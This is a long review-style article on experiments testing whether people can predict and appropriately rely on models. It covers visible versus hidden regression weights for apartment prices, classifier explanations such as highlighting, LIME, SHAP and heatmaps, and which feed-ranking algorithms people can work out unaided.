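The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York City and had sold between 2013 and 2015. Each came with eight features: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The simpler version used only the two most predictive features, with weights rounded to make them readable:

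$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

One of the test apartments had two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet. The model adds \$700,000 for the bathrooms and \$1,140,000 for the floor area, then subtracts \$260,000, which gives \$1,580,000. Participants saw this rounded to the nearest \$100,000, as \$1.6 million. The apartment had sold for \$1.75 million, so a guess of \$1.6 million would have predicted the model's output perfectly but been \$150,000 below the sale price.

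The other version used all eight features. The researchers kept the three numbers above and fitted weights for the remaining six features. This version prices the same apartment at \$1,573,970, which also rounds to \$1.6 million. For the ordinary test cases, they picked only apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. Every participant with a model therefore saw the same outputs for these apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

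As a side effect of this selection, the six extra features together never move the price by more than about \$75,000 on the ten ordinary test apartments. A person who saw eight weights could have ignored the six extra ones, done the two-feature sum, and got the right rounded price every time, but the participants had no way of knowing this.

### What participants saw and did

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each to one of five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features and either visible or hidden weights. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, so people with the two-feature model had information the model didn't use.

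The learning phase covered ten apartments. For each one, participants with a model saw its predicted price, estimated the sale price themselves, and then saw the actual price. This taught them what prices the model tended to give and how far off they usually were, but participants did not practise predicting the model's output.

Participants were tested on twelve new apartments. For each one, those with a model first guessed the model's price and rated their confidence. They then saw the model's price, rated how likely it was to be right, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. They did not learn the real prices during the test. The groups allowed to see the model's weights had them on screen throughout, so they could calculate the model's price without having to remember the formula.

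The last two apartments had odd layouts. The averages for the other ten were as follows.

| | Two features, visible | Eight features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 248 | 247 | 247 | 256 | 252 |
| Guess of the model's price: average miss | \$132,000 | \$261,000 | \$206,000 | \$239,000 | – |
| Own estimate: average distance from the model's price | \$155,000 | \$164,000 | \$144,000 | \$151,000 | – |
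| Own estimate: average distance from the sale price | \$233,000 | \$248,000 | \$232,000 | \$234,000 | \$331,000 |

### Better guesses without better reliance

Simulation error, the researchers' term for the average miss in guessing the model's price, is the mean absolute error described earlier. Seeing the weights reduced this error by about a third when the model had two weights. With eight weights, people who saw them guessed slightly worse than people who did not, and worst of the four groups.

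All the groups had learned something about the level of prices. Someone who guessed \$1.2 million for every apartment would have missed the model's rounded price by \$390,000 on average. It is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy came from knowing the model and how much from a general sense of what apartments cost, because participants did not price the apartments themselves before guessing the model's price. This omission matters less for the comparison between groups, since random assignment should have spread knowledge of the housing market evenly among them.

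The \$132,000 error is still large for people who had the whole formula on screen and could have reduced it to zero with a pocket calculator. The two-feature model easily meets Lipton's definition of simulatability, but many participants must have estimated roughly or not tried. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) observed both rough calculation and a shortcut in which people look for the features with the strongest influence in one direction. They built a computer model of these strategies and compared it with the answers of 340 people who predicted a classifier's labels. In their analysis, rough calculation did worse than the shortcut when the numbers were larger.

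Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected people to stay closer to the visible two-feature model than to the hidden eight-feature one. People's estimates differed from the models' prices by an average of \$155,000 and \$151,000 respectively, which was not a significant difference. Every group would have been more accurate if it had stayed closer to the model. The rounded prices on screen missed the sale prices by an average of \$165,000, while people who had seen those prices missed by \$232,000 or more. The model made them much more accurate than people without one, but they lost part of that benefit by adjusting its prices.

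Participants with the visible two-feature model also reported more confidence in its prices than those with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this difference. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, reproduced the main results but not the difference in confidence. Participants' guesses of the model's price were off by an average of \$12,000 for the visible two-feature model and \$20,000 to \$26,000 for the others.

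Better guesses changed so little partly because people saw the model's price before giving their own estimate. By then, someone who had guessed \$1.6 million and someone who had guessed \$1.1 million both knew that it was \$1.6 million. They still needed to know how far that price was likely to be from the sale price, and in which direction. The formula doesn't contain this information, and the only direct evidence of it was the ten sale prices that all the groups had seen in the learning phase.

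Seeing a formula can also give people reasons to depart from it. Participants could see that the two-feature model ignored the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, and may have corrected for the omission. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem, after a model that predicts cinema visits well but should be ignored if the person has just broken a leg. Adding all six missing features made the model hardly any more accurate, so they were seldom worth a correction, but nobody told the participants this. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for total rooms, which compensates for the overlap with bedrooms but may have looked like a mistake.

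### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The formula adds \$350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The researchers used this weakness to choose the last two apartments. One was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at \$1.19 million, but it had sold for \$649,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at \$1.5 million, which is almost certainly too high, although there is no sale price to compare it with.

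The researchers found this error boundary by looking at the weights, and say it would have been harder to find in a black box. Seeing the model's workings thus helped experts who had time to study it predict its errors, and the researchers had hoped it would help participants in the same way.

For the three-bathroom apartment, the four groups' average estimates ranged from \$1.25 million to \$1.48 million. People who saw the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price. The effect was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second.

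For the two-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's workings ended up no closer to its price than the others, yet they missed the sale price by more. Both can be true because distance from the model's price counts guesses above and below it alike. Someone who raised the model's price of \$1.19 million to \$1.4 million moved away from the model and made the error worse. People who had no model at all came closest to the sale price.

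### The information-overload account

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. The first part is information overload. A display full of numbers draws attention away from the apartment, so people fail to notice that it has three bathrooms and only one bedroom. The second is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay near a number they can already see. While participants chose their own price, their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. Those who could see the model's workings had correctly guessed a high price. Those who couldn't had assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and their lower guess was a worse prediction of the model but a better starting point for their own estimate.

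The third experiment, with 999 participants in the analysis, changed the starting point. People first priced all twelve apartments before they had heard of any model. They then saw the model's prices and could revise their own. The researchers measured the revision by weight of advice. With $u_1$ for the first estimate, $u_2$ for the final one and $m$ for the model's price,

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

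A person who starts at \$1.2 million, sees a model price of \$1.6 million and settles on \$1.3 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Whether the screen attributed the hidden model's prices to a model or to a "Human Expert" made no difference either.

This time, people who saw the workings corrected the two large mistakes as well as people who didn't. They had already studied each apartment once, and the number in front of them was their own first estimate. Either change could explain the improvement.

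A pilot for this experiment suggests another way visible workings may weaken an independent check. People saw the model's price right after first estimating each apartment's price, then moved on to the next apartment. Those with the visible two-feature model began to make first estimates closer to the model's price than other people's, before they had seen that price. They had apparently adopted its weights. This is the reverse of projection, because the person comes to judge as the model does. It should make the model easier to predict, but a person who has come to value every bathroom at \$350,000, as the model does, would find it hard to object to that figure.

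The fourth experiment tested the overload account with 800 people and only the two-feature model. It dropped the step of guessing the model's price, so no such guess could act as an anchor. For half of the participants, a red message appeared with the oddly laid out apartments. It told them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into consideration. One of these apartments was the three-bathroom one from before, and the other had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. The participants' average estimates were:

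| | Model's price | Visible, no message | Hidden, no message | Visible, message | Hidden, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | \$1.5 million | \$1.43 million | \$1.32 million | \$1.27 million | \$1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | \$1.1 million | \$1.03 million | \$0.92 million | \$0.89 million | \$0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the workings again stayed about \$110,000 closer to the inflated price of each apartment, so anchoring on their own guesses of the model's output can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it shrank to about \$50,000, which is not significantly different from zero. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that this shrinkage could also be due to chance.

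These results fit the overload account but don't rule out other explanations. The message gave people an instruction as well as directing their attention, so it would also have helped those who had noticed the three bathrooms but accepted the price because the formula made it look well founded. The researchers did not track what participants looked at, and say they can't tell whether anyone understood why the model was wrong.

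The evidence from adding features is also mixed. If more numbers cause more overload, eight visible weights should hinder error correction more than two, but the number of features had no strong effect on error correction. On the ordinary apartments, the group with eight visible weights came last on every measure. It was far worse at guessing the model's price, but its own estimates were at most \$16,000 less accurate than those of the other groups with a model. That difference is about 1% of the average sale price and probably doesn't matter in practice, according to the 2021 paper.

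### How far the results carry

The participants received a fixed fee of between \$1.00 and \$2.50, so a careless estimate lost them nothing. Someone about to buy the apartment would have more reason to do the sum and wonder about the third bathroom, and an estate agent might notice that bathroom at once. The sessions were also short. Hotline screeners see the same display for years, so one that overwhelms a newcomer may not distract them.

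The finding about errors rests on three apartments, which the model overprices for the same reason and which all came at or near the end of the test. The result might differ for a formula whose errors were harder to see. The model was also far simpler than most current ones, and nobody could display the workings of a large neural network as two weights. The groups with hidden workings are a better guide to such networks, since they had no reason to think that their model was simple.

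The analysis compares groups, so it doesn't show whether the people within a group who predicted the model best were better or worse at correcting it. The data and code are public, so other researchers could check this.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly repeated the apartment experiments, but newer studies take up parts of them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that visible weights helped people most in predicting a model that rated wines, where the features had roughly linear effects. If-then rules helped more for a model that sorted mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. The form of the workings therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

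The newer results on reliance mostly agree with the older ones. In a house-price task in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people could follow the AI's price or enter their own, and they tended to make larger errors when they entered their own.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, came closer to the original question. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day, and were paid a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Some saw graphs of how each of six features affected the model's forecast, and others saw no workings. In two of the three versions of the task, people had to decide at the start whether to use the model. Those who saw the graphs chose the model slightly more often and made slightly smaller errors, but neither difference was significant. Letting people adjust the forecasts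 made them significantly more willing to use the model.

The bonus makes it less likely that the earlier result was due only to a lack of incentive. But only 180 people faced the choice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Some participants made useful corrections, since 68 beat the model and 67 of those had access to its forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues did not ask people to predict the model's output or pick cases on which it fails badly, so their results don't show whether visible workings make large errors harder to catch when people are paid for accuracy.

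## Whether explanations teach people to predict a classifier

Most classifiers now in use have too many weights to show on a screen, so the people who oversee them usually get an explanation of each output instead, most often a feature attribution. Since 2020, several experiments have tested whether such explanations teach people to predict a classifier, and have found gains that were small or limited to certain tasks. When people in these experiments fail to learn, it is hard to tell why. The explanation itself may have been wrong, because nobody knows for certain what determined a large neural network's output. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the classifier, which let them set exactly how accurate each explanation was.

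### Highlights that miss part of the target

Baer and colleagues used curves of 200 points, each with a peak or valley 30 points long that determined its class. The rest of the curve varied at random. They randomly divided 200 people into four groups. One group saw highlighting exactly over the peak or valley. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley and the rest covered a neighbouring part of the curve. The highlighting otherwise looked the same in every group. Participants predicted the class of 20 practice curves, with feedback after each, and then of 20 test curves without feedback.

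| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Participants | Test accuracy (95% interval) | Difference from full overlap, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% (62 to 76) | – |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% (57 to 68) | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% (51 to 58) | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% (49 to 56) | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) |

The intervals for test accuracy are approximations calculated from the published standard deviations and group sizes. Guessing gives 50%, so people learned almost nothing from highlighting that was 70% correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% correct highlighting is inconclusive, because the true difference could be zero or more than ten points, which Baer and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest loss that would matter.

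Accuracy was only slightly lower at 55% than at 70%, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a sign of a threshold somewhere above 70%. But accuracy at 70% was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall. A steady decline that stopped at chance would produce much the same results.

Learning began early in the group with exact highlighting. By the seventh practice curve, the interval around its running average accuracy was entirely above 50%, and it stayed above 50% for the rest of practice. In the other three groups, the interval included 50% throughout practice. The 85% group still did better than chance on the test, so some of its members probably learned late in practice, when their earlier guesses were still pulling down the running average.

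In the group with exact highlighting, which averaged 69%, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near 50%. Someone who guessed would get 16 or more right about once in 170 attempts. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate highlighting therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

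### Accurate predictions and wrong descriptions

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders checked whether each answer mentioned local peaks or valleys. Fourteen people in the 100% group and 17 in the 85% group mentioned them, about a quarter to a third of each group, compared with only four in the 70% group and two in the 55% group.

Of the 14 people who could name the rule under exact highlighting, 12 could also apply it, scoring at least 80%. Another 11 people scored at least 80% without naming the rule. Nine described a different pattern and two reported none. Luck can't explain so many high scores. These 11 people may have learned to connect certain shapes under the highlighting with certain classes without being able to put this into words. Some of their short answers may also have been coded wrongly. A single open question isn't enough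 to tell which explanation is right.

The difference between predicting a classifier's output and describing its rule matters for oversight. Someone who predicts well but wrongly believes that the classifier follows the overall trend of a curve would misdescribe it to colleagues and would have trouble judging whether its rule makes sense for the task.

In the 85% group, nine of the 17 people who named the rule scored below 80%. A person who knows that a peak means class A still has to find the right peak, which is harder when the highlighting has shifted sideways. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting and not the curve underneath it. They may not have realised that the highlighting marked where to look and that the shape of the curve there indicated the class.

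Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy. In the group with exact highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% group, 40% still agreed, as did 37% in the 55% group, although hardly anyone in either group could predict the AI. Baer and colleagues also correlated five ratings of the explanations with accuracy. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 with exact highlighting, and most were close to zero in the other groups.

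Even with exact highlighting, the ratings correlated with accuracy mainly among the 23 people who predicted well. Among the other 28, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. This result is tentative, because splitting people by their test scores leaves few in each group and weakens any correlation. If it holds, asking people whether they understand a system would reveal the least about the people who most need help.

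Earlier studies also found a gap between rated and tested understanding. In 2020, Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions of the model's output for an edited input. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, links the gap to the illusion of explanatory depth, lay people's tendency to overrate their understanding of complex systems. In one study it covers, people consistently lowered their ratings after they had to apply what they thought they understood.

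### Film reviews, incomes and photographs

Hase and Bansal tested real neural networks on two tasks. One network judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive or negative, and the other judged from census records whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

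- LIME, which lists the most influential words or features with a weight for each;
- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output whenever it applies;
- Prototype, which shows a similar known case;
- Decision Boundary, which shows a series of edits that would flip the output;
- Composite, a combination of the other four.

The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The columns for reviews and incomes combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two columns combine the review and income data.

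| | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one significant result in twenty on average. The estimates are also imprecise. The interval for LIME on incomes runs from about 2 to 20 points, and most of the other intervals are at least as wide. The experiment therefore can't show that the other methods are useless, but it makes a large, general benefit unlikely. Combining four explanations did not clearly help either, although people rated the combination among the best.

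*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has since applied the counterfactual test to language models that explain their own answers.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a larger sample and assigned each person to a single condition, so that nobody could improve just by seeing the same cases twice. They collected data from 1,150 online workers and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five new images with the classifier's labels and then predicted its labels for seven more.

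While studying, some participants saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's label. Others saw either no heatmap or one that marked the visually striking parts of the image regardless of the classifier. Nobody saw a heatmap during the tests. Average accuracy over the three tests was as follows:

| | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Six attribution methods, worst to best |
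|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 66% to 82% |
| Leaves of two plant families | 75% | 77% | 80% to 85% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 56% | 54% to 60% |

The classifier for huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow. Three of the six methods clearly helped people discover this, and the best, Grad-CAM, raised their accuracy by about 21 points. Three methods also clearly helped with the leaves, by up to ten points, but Grad-CAM was not among them. None helped with the foxes. A gain in one task is therefore weak evidence that the same method will help in another.

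### Correcting projection with chosen examples

People start these experiments with opinions about what the pictures show, and tend to assume that the classifier shares them. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tried to correct this assumption. In each trial, people saw a photograph and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which label an image classifier had chosen. They received no feedback. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier had mislabelled about two-thirds of them.

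A person who recognised every object and expected the classifier to do the same would match all of its correct labels and none of its wrong ones, for an overall score of 33%. The 76 people who saw no explanation came close to this pattern, matching 85% of the classifier's correct labels but only 33% of its wrong ones. The more familiar the objects were, the better people predicted the correct labels and the worse they predicted the errors. Yang and colleagues inferred projection from these results, as they did not ask people what they themselves saw in the pictures.

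Their remedy, Bayesian teaching, chooses examples by simulating a learner. Write $d^*$ for the photograph, $y^*$ for the classifier's label and $f_L$ for the probability that the simulated learner gives that label after seeing a set of examples. The chance of choosing a set is then

$$P(\text{examples}) \propto f_L(y^* \mid d^*, \text{examples})$$

In the barn trial, for instance, the method looks for two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles that would lead the simulated learner to answer "flagpole", as the classifier did. The full explanation also included heatmaps for the photograph and the examples. The 66 people who received it did better overall, but only because they predicted more of the classifier's errors.

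| | No explanation | Examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Most of the improvement in predicting the classifier's mistakes seems to have come from the heatmaps. Across all 15 versions of the experiment, which involved 631 people, heatmaps improved predictions where the classifier was wrong and worsened them where it was right. They may have helped people notice when the classifier was relying on something irrelevant. Well-chosen examples helped more than random ones where the classifier was right, but made no clear difference where it was wrong.

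The overall gain also depends on how often the classifier errs. If it were right on 90% of photographs and people predicted its right and wrong labels at the same rates as before, they would predict about 80% of all its labels without an explanation and 75% with one. Explanations would improve people's predictions overall only if the classifier were right less than about 64% of the time. Explanations might still be worthwhile for someone whose main job is to catch errors.

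The experiment also doesn't show that people learned anything they could use on their own. The examples and heatmaps were on the screen during the test, and the method had selected them to point towards the classifier's answer for the photograph shown. To find out whether Bayesian teaching has a lasting effect, researchers would have to test people on new photographs without any explanation.

### Why explanations fail to improve predictions

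An explanation may fail because it misdescribes the model. The results with shifted highlighting show that this alone can prevent learning. But there must be other causes, because more than half of the people with exact highlighting scored below 80%. In the experiments of Colin and colleagues, the heatmap methods that scored best on a common computed measure of faithfulness also weren't the ones that helped people most. That measure is how far the classifier's confidence falls when the pixels a heatmap marks as important are removed. Baer and colleagues cite a newer comparison of three heatmap methods, by Kares and colleagues (2026), in which the best method depended on whether the methods were judged by self-reports, tests of understanding or computed scores.

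An explanation can also be correct for one case without showing what the model will do in the next. Hase and Bansal describe a review that called a film "bittersweet", which the model judged positive. The model switched to negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were changed. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes a positive output very likely, but this rule doesn't cover reviews without that word. LIME gave three of the changed words weights too small to suggest that they mattered. After seeing explanations, people predicted the model's output for this review correctly only seven times out of 13.

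Colin and colleagues suspect a similar gap in the fox task. A heatmap may show that the classifier uses the ears, but not whether it responds to pointed or rounded ones. In the husky and wolf task, the location was enough because people could see that the marked area was snow. The highlighted regions of the two kinds of fox scored as very similar on a computed visual measure, and across the three tasks, the methods helped less when the regions were more alike. With only three tasks, other differences between them could account for this.

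In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) also gave a mathematical reason to expect such gaps. They studied a family of methods that includes SHAP, which divides an output among the features so that their contributions add up. They proved that these methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how moderately complex models behave. For a clearly defined question, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. Hotline screeners did this when they removed a relative and ran the tool again. Participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) could likewise edit a text and watch the classifier's output change.

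Finally, people may fail to work out the rule from an explanation that contains it. Exact highlighting gave participants all the information they needed, but many still didn't learn the rule within 20 practice curves.

Forgetting can also make a classifier harder to predict. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned once the examples were gone. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found in 2026 that people predicted a classifier less accurately when they had to recall its if-then rules than when they could read them, but found no such drop for weights. People were also worse at changing an input to get a different output than at predicting the output for a given input. Changing the input required them to reason backwards from the output they wanted.

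### A program that gets the same explanation

When people can't predict a classifier from its explanations, researchers can give the same material to a machine-learning program that is good at finding patterns. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained such a program on the same cases and explanations that people would see, then tested it on new ones. If the program also fails, the explanations probably lack the necessary information, whereas if it succeeds, the information is there but people don't use it.

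In the counterfactual test, people and programs predicted whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. They saw a case, the model's output and, in most groups, an explanation. Each group of 20 people answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it.

| | Program, 16 training cases | Program, 1,000 training cases | People (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
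| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% (57 to 82) |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% (35 to 48) |
| No explanation | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% (43 to 54) |

The two attribution methods fail for different reasons. SHAP scores barely helped even a program trained on 1,000 cases, so better teaching would hardly have helped the people who saw them. LIME scores contained nearly all the information needed to predict the classifier, and the program learned to use it after 16 cases, about as many as people had for practice. Many people also learned to read LIME scores, but others did not, much as with exact highlighting.

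SHAP is unsuited to predicting how a model's output changes as a feature changes, as the hotline tool from the first example shows. Suppose a family has one earlier report and the average family has three. SHAP might give that feature a score of −2, because having so few reports lowers the family's risk score compared with the average. A reader could easily conclude that more reports would lower it further, but a second report would raise it. LIME does estimate how the output changes as a feature changes. SHAP did better in another task, where people and programs had to detect a fault in a model's training data, and LIME was much less useful there. Whether an explanation contains enough information therefore depends on what people need to predict.

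Chen and colleagues also report results for forward simulation, where programs given LIME explanations reached 94% to 100% accuracy, compared with 82% for people. This comparison is less informative because the human figure, which comes from Hase and Bansal's income task, combines forward and counterfactual tests. Hase and Bansal's participants also had no explanations on screen during the forward tests, while the programs were given them. Since a LIME explanation nearly reveals the output, the programs could get the answer without learning anything about the model.

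Other researchers have used language models as the learner. *ConSim* (2025) did so to test explanations that describe a classifier in terms of general concepts. A language model is easy to instruct, but its training may let it predict some labels without using the explanation.

No published experiment seems to have separated all three causes. An experiment could do so by combining the shifted highlighting of Baer and colleagues with a trained program and a group of people who see no highlighting. If the program did well with exact highlighting but badly at 70% overlap, the misdescription itself would have destroyed the information. If it still did well at 70%, which is plausible because the highlighting would still cover most of the peak, people's near-chance scores at that level would mostly reflect trouble reading the highlighting. The group without highlighting would show whether misplaced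 highlighting is worse than none. Baer and colleagues could not test this because all their participants saw highlighting.

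## Which ranking algorithms people can predict without being told the rule

Popowski and colleagues showed people a social media feed that an algorithm had sorted, and tested whether they could work out enough of the rule to order new posts the same way. These participants got no explanation of the algorithm, whereas people in the classifier experiments studied explanations and often still couldn't predict the outputs. Popowski's participants did well with some algorithms that run on large neural networks and little better than chance with others that only count commas or pronouns, so an algorithm's internal complexity is a poor guide to whether people can predict it.

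### Three conditions for a predictable algorithm

Popowski and colleagues start from an older account of how people form mental models, in which people notice what a system responds to, combine these observations into a single picture, and apply that picture to new cases. The researchers attach one condition to each step and claim that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets all three.

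In the noticing step, a concept is available if it comes to mind easily when people look at the algorithm's output. The number of likes is available because it appears under every post, while the number of bananas its author ate that day is not, because nobody would think of it. Availability also depends on the setting. Sport is a familiar topic, but few people would look for it in a feed of political posts.

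An algorithm is compact if people can hold what it does in mind as one idea. It can use many features if people already group those features together. Expert chess players can rebuild a board after a brief look because they remember groups of pieces, while beginners have to remember each piece separately. Similarly, a regular user of social media may think of likes, views and retweets as "engagement", but no familiar idea covers a score made of likes minus toxicity plus recency.

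Alignment concerns the last step, applying the concept. An algorithm is aligned with a person if both get the same results when they apply the same concept. A ranking by humour would be poorly aligned with anyone who finds different things funny. This meaning of alignment is narrower than the one used in debates about whether AI systems share human values.

One algorithm in the experiment ranked posts by severe toxicity, using a neural network that websites use to moderate comments. It meets all three conditions, since extreme abuse stands out, people think of it as one thing, and they mostly agree with the network about which posts contain it. Three others each fail one condition:

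- Ranking by the share of commas in a post's punctuation fails availability. Anyone could apply this rule once told, but hardly anyone thinks of it.
- One algorithm ranks posts by writing quality or by the reverse, depending on whether a post has more than the median number of likes. It fails compactness.
- Ranking by likes fails alignment if the researchers randomly swap some of the posts' positions.

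### Choosing between two unseen posts

Popowski and colleagues registered their hypothesis and analysis plan in advance. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each to one of 25 algorithms, about 50 per algorithm. The posts were all political and came from Twitter/X users' home feeds. Each showed its text, date, and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views.

In the exposure phase, participants studied the sorted feed for at least a minute. The feed first showed six posts from the top of the ranking and six from the bottom, and participants could add eight more at a time. In the practice phase, they saw ten pairs of new posts, chose the one in each pair that the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. They could reopen the original feed at any time. The test phase had 30 more pairs and no feedback. Participants earned \$5, plus ten cents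 for each correct answer beyond the fifteenth. At the end, they described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked.

People predicted 85% of pairs correctly for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the other twenty. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable of the five and 61.6% for the most predictable of the twenty.

The table shows accuracy by condition. The figures are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the published regression, so they differ slightly from the raw averages.

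| Available | Compact | Aligned | Algorithms | Example | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Severe toxicity | 89% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 | Share of commas | 58% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 | Writing quality or its reverse, depending on likes | 53% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4 | Likes, with random swaps | 58% |
| No | No | Yes | 2 | Pronoun ratio plus word length plus punctuation | 58% |
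| No | Yes | No | 2 | Relevance to winter, vaguely specified | 53% |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | Mix of four conservative values, rated inaccurately | 49% |
| No | No | No | 2 | Caring, rated inaccurately, plus share of commas | 48% |

An algorithm that fails one condition seems almost as hard to predict as one that fails all three. In the regression, only the combination of all three conditions had a significant effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out smaller effects of single conditions. For an algorithm that meets none of the conditions, adding alignment alone could do anything from lowering accuracy by about three points to raising it by about twenty.

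Two of the five predictable algorithms simply sort posts by likes or by date. The other three use large models. One is the toxicity network, and the other two use the language model GPT-4o's ratings of how well each post was written and how far it was presented as factual. The unpredictable algorithms include some that simply count commas, first-person pronouns or odd digits.

The groups are unlikely to have separated so cleanly by chance, but the researchers chose the algorithms to be clear cases, and some are contrived. Their regression accounts for differences between people but not between algorithms of the same type. Only five algorithms meet every condition, so the results are weak evidence of how predictable a sixth would be. Few of the 25 algorithms resemble those that platforms use, and none adapts to the individual user.

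### People who found the rule and people who did not

Two of the researchers rated how closely each participant's description matched the true rule, from 0 for no match to 3 for a full match. People with a full match predicted 97.5% of pairs correctly, people with a close match predicted 90%, and those whose description was completely wrong averaged 55%. Most people didn't find the right rule, but those who did seldom had trouble applying it.

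Of the 1,250 participants, 133 gave a full or close match to their algorithm's rule. Of those, 125 were among the roughly 250 people whose algorithm met all three conditions. That is about half of the people in those groups, although Popowski and colleagues report 61%, which doesn't fit their group sizes. Only eight of the roughly 1,000 people whose algorithm failed a condition gave a full or close match.

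The other participants mostly settled on features that were easy to see. Where the algorithm ignored engagement, 44% of participants still thought it used likes, replies or similar counts, and 19% wrongly thought it used the posting time. About half of all participants named a single feature. More than 50 described adding features after practice questions had contradicted their first idea. One began with the posting time, then added engagement, then wondered whether the political text mattered too. People who listed several features rarely said how the features combined, so practice questions could hardly prove them wrong, but the lists also gave them little help in choosing between two posts.

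When alignment was poor, many people never settled on the right concept, because the practice questions seemed to contradict it. One participant saw a ranking by factual presentation with random swaps, suspected that it separated news from opinion, and then gave up the idea. If the swaps had reversed one pair in five, the correct rule would have failed on two of the ten practice questions on average. This differs from the three-step account, which suggests that people would find the right concept and apply it, but get some answers wrong because the algorithm applies it differently.

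### Testing the "if and only if" claim

Popowski and colleagues found that some people predicted well even when one of the three conditions failed. One hundred participants, about 8% of the total, predicted at least 80% of pairs correctly, although the rule they described had little or nothing to do with the real one. One woman got 87% right by putting the post with fewer words on top, although her algorithm used a formula of likes, retweets and views. Two people in the first-person pronoun group got nearly every pair right by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old. These rules worked only by coincidence in the posts the researchers had collected.

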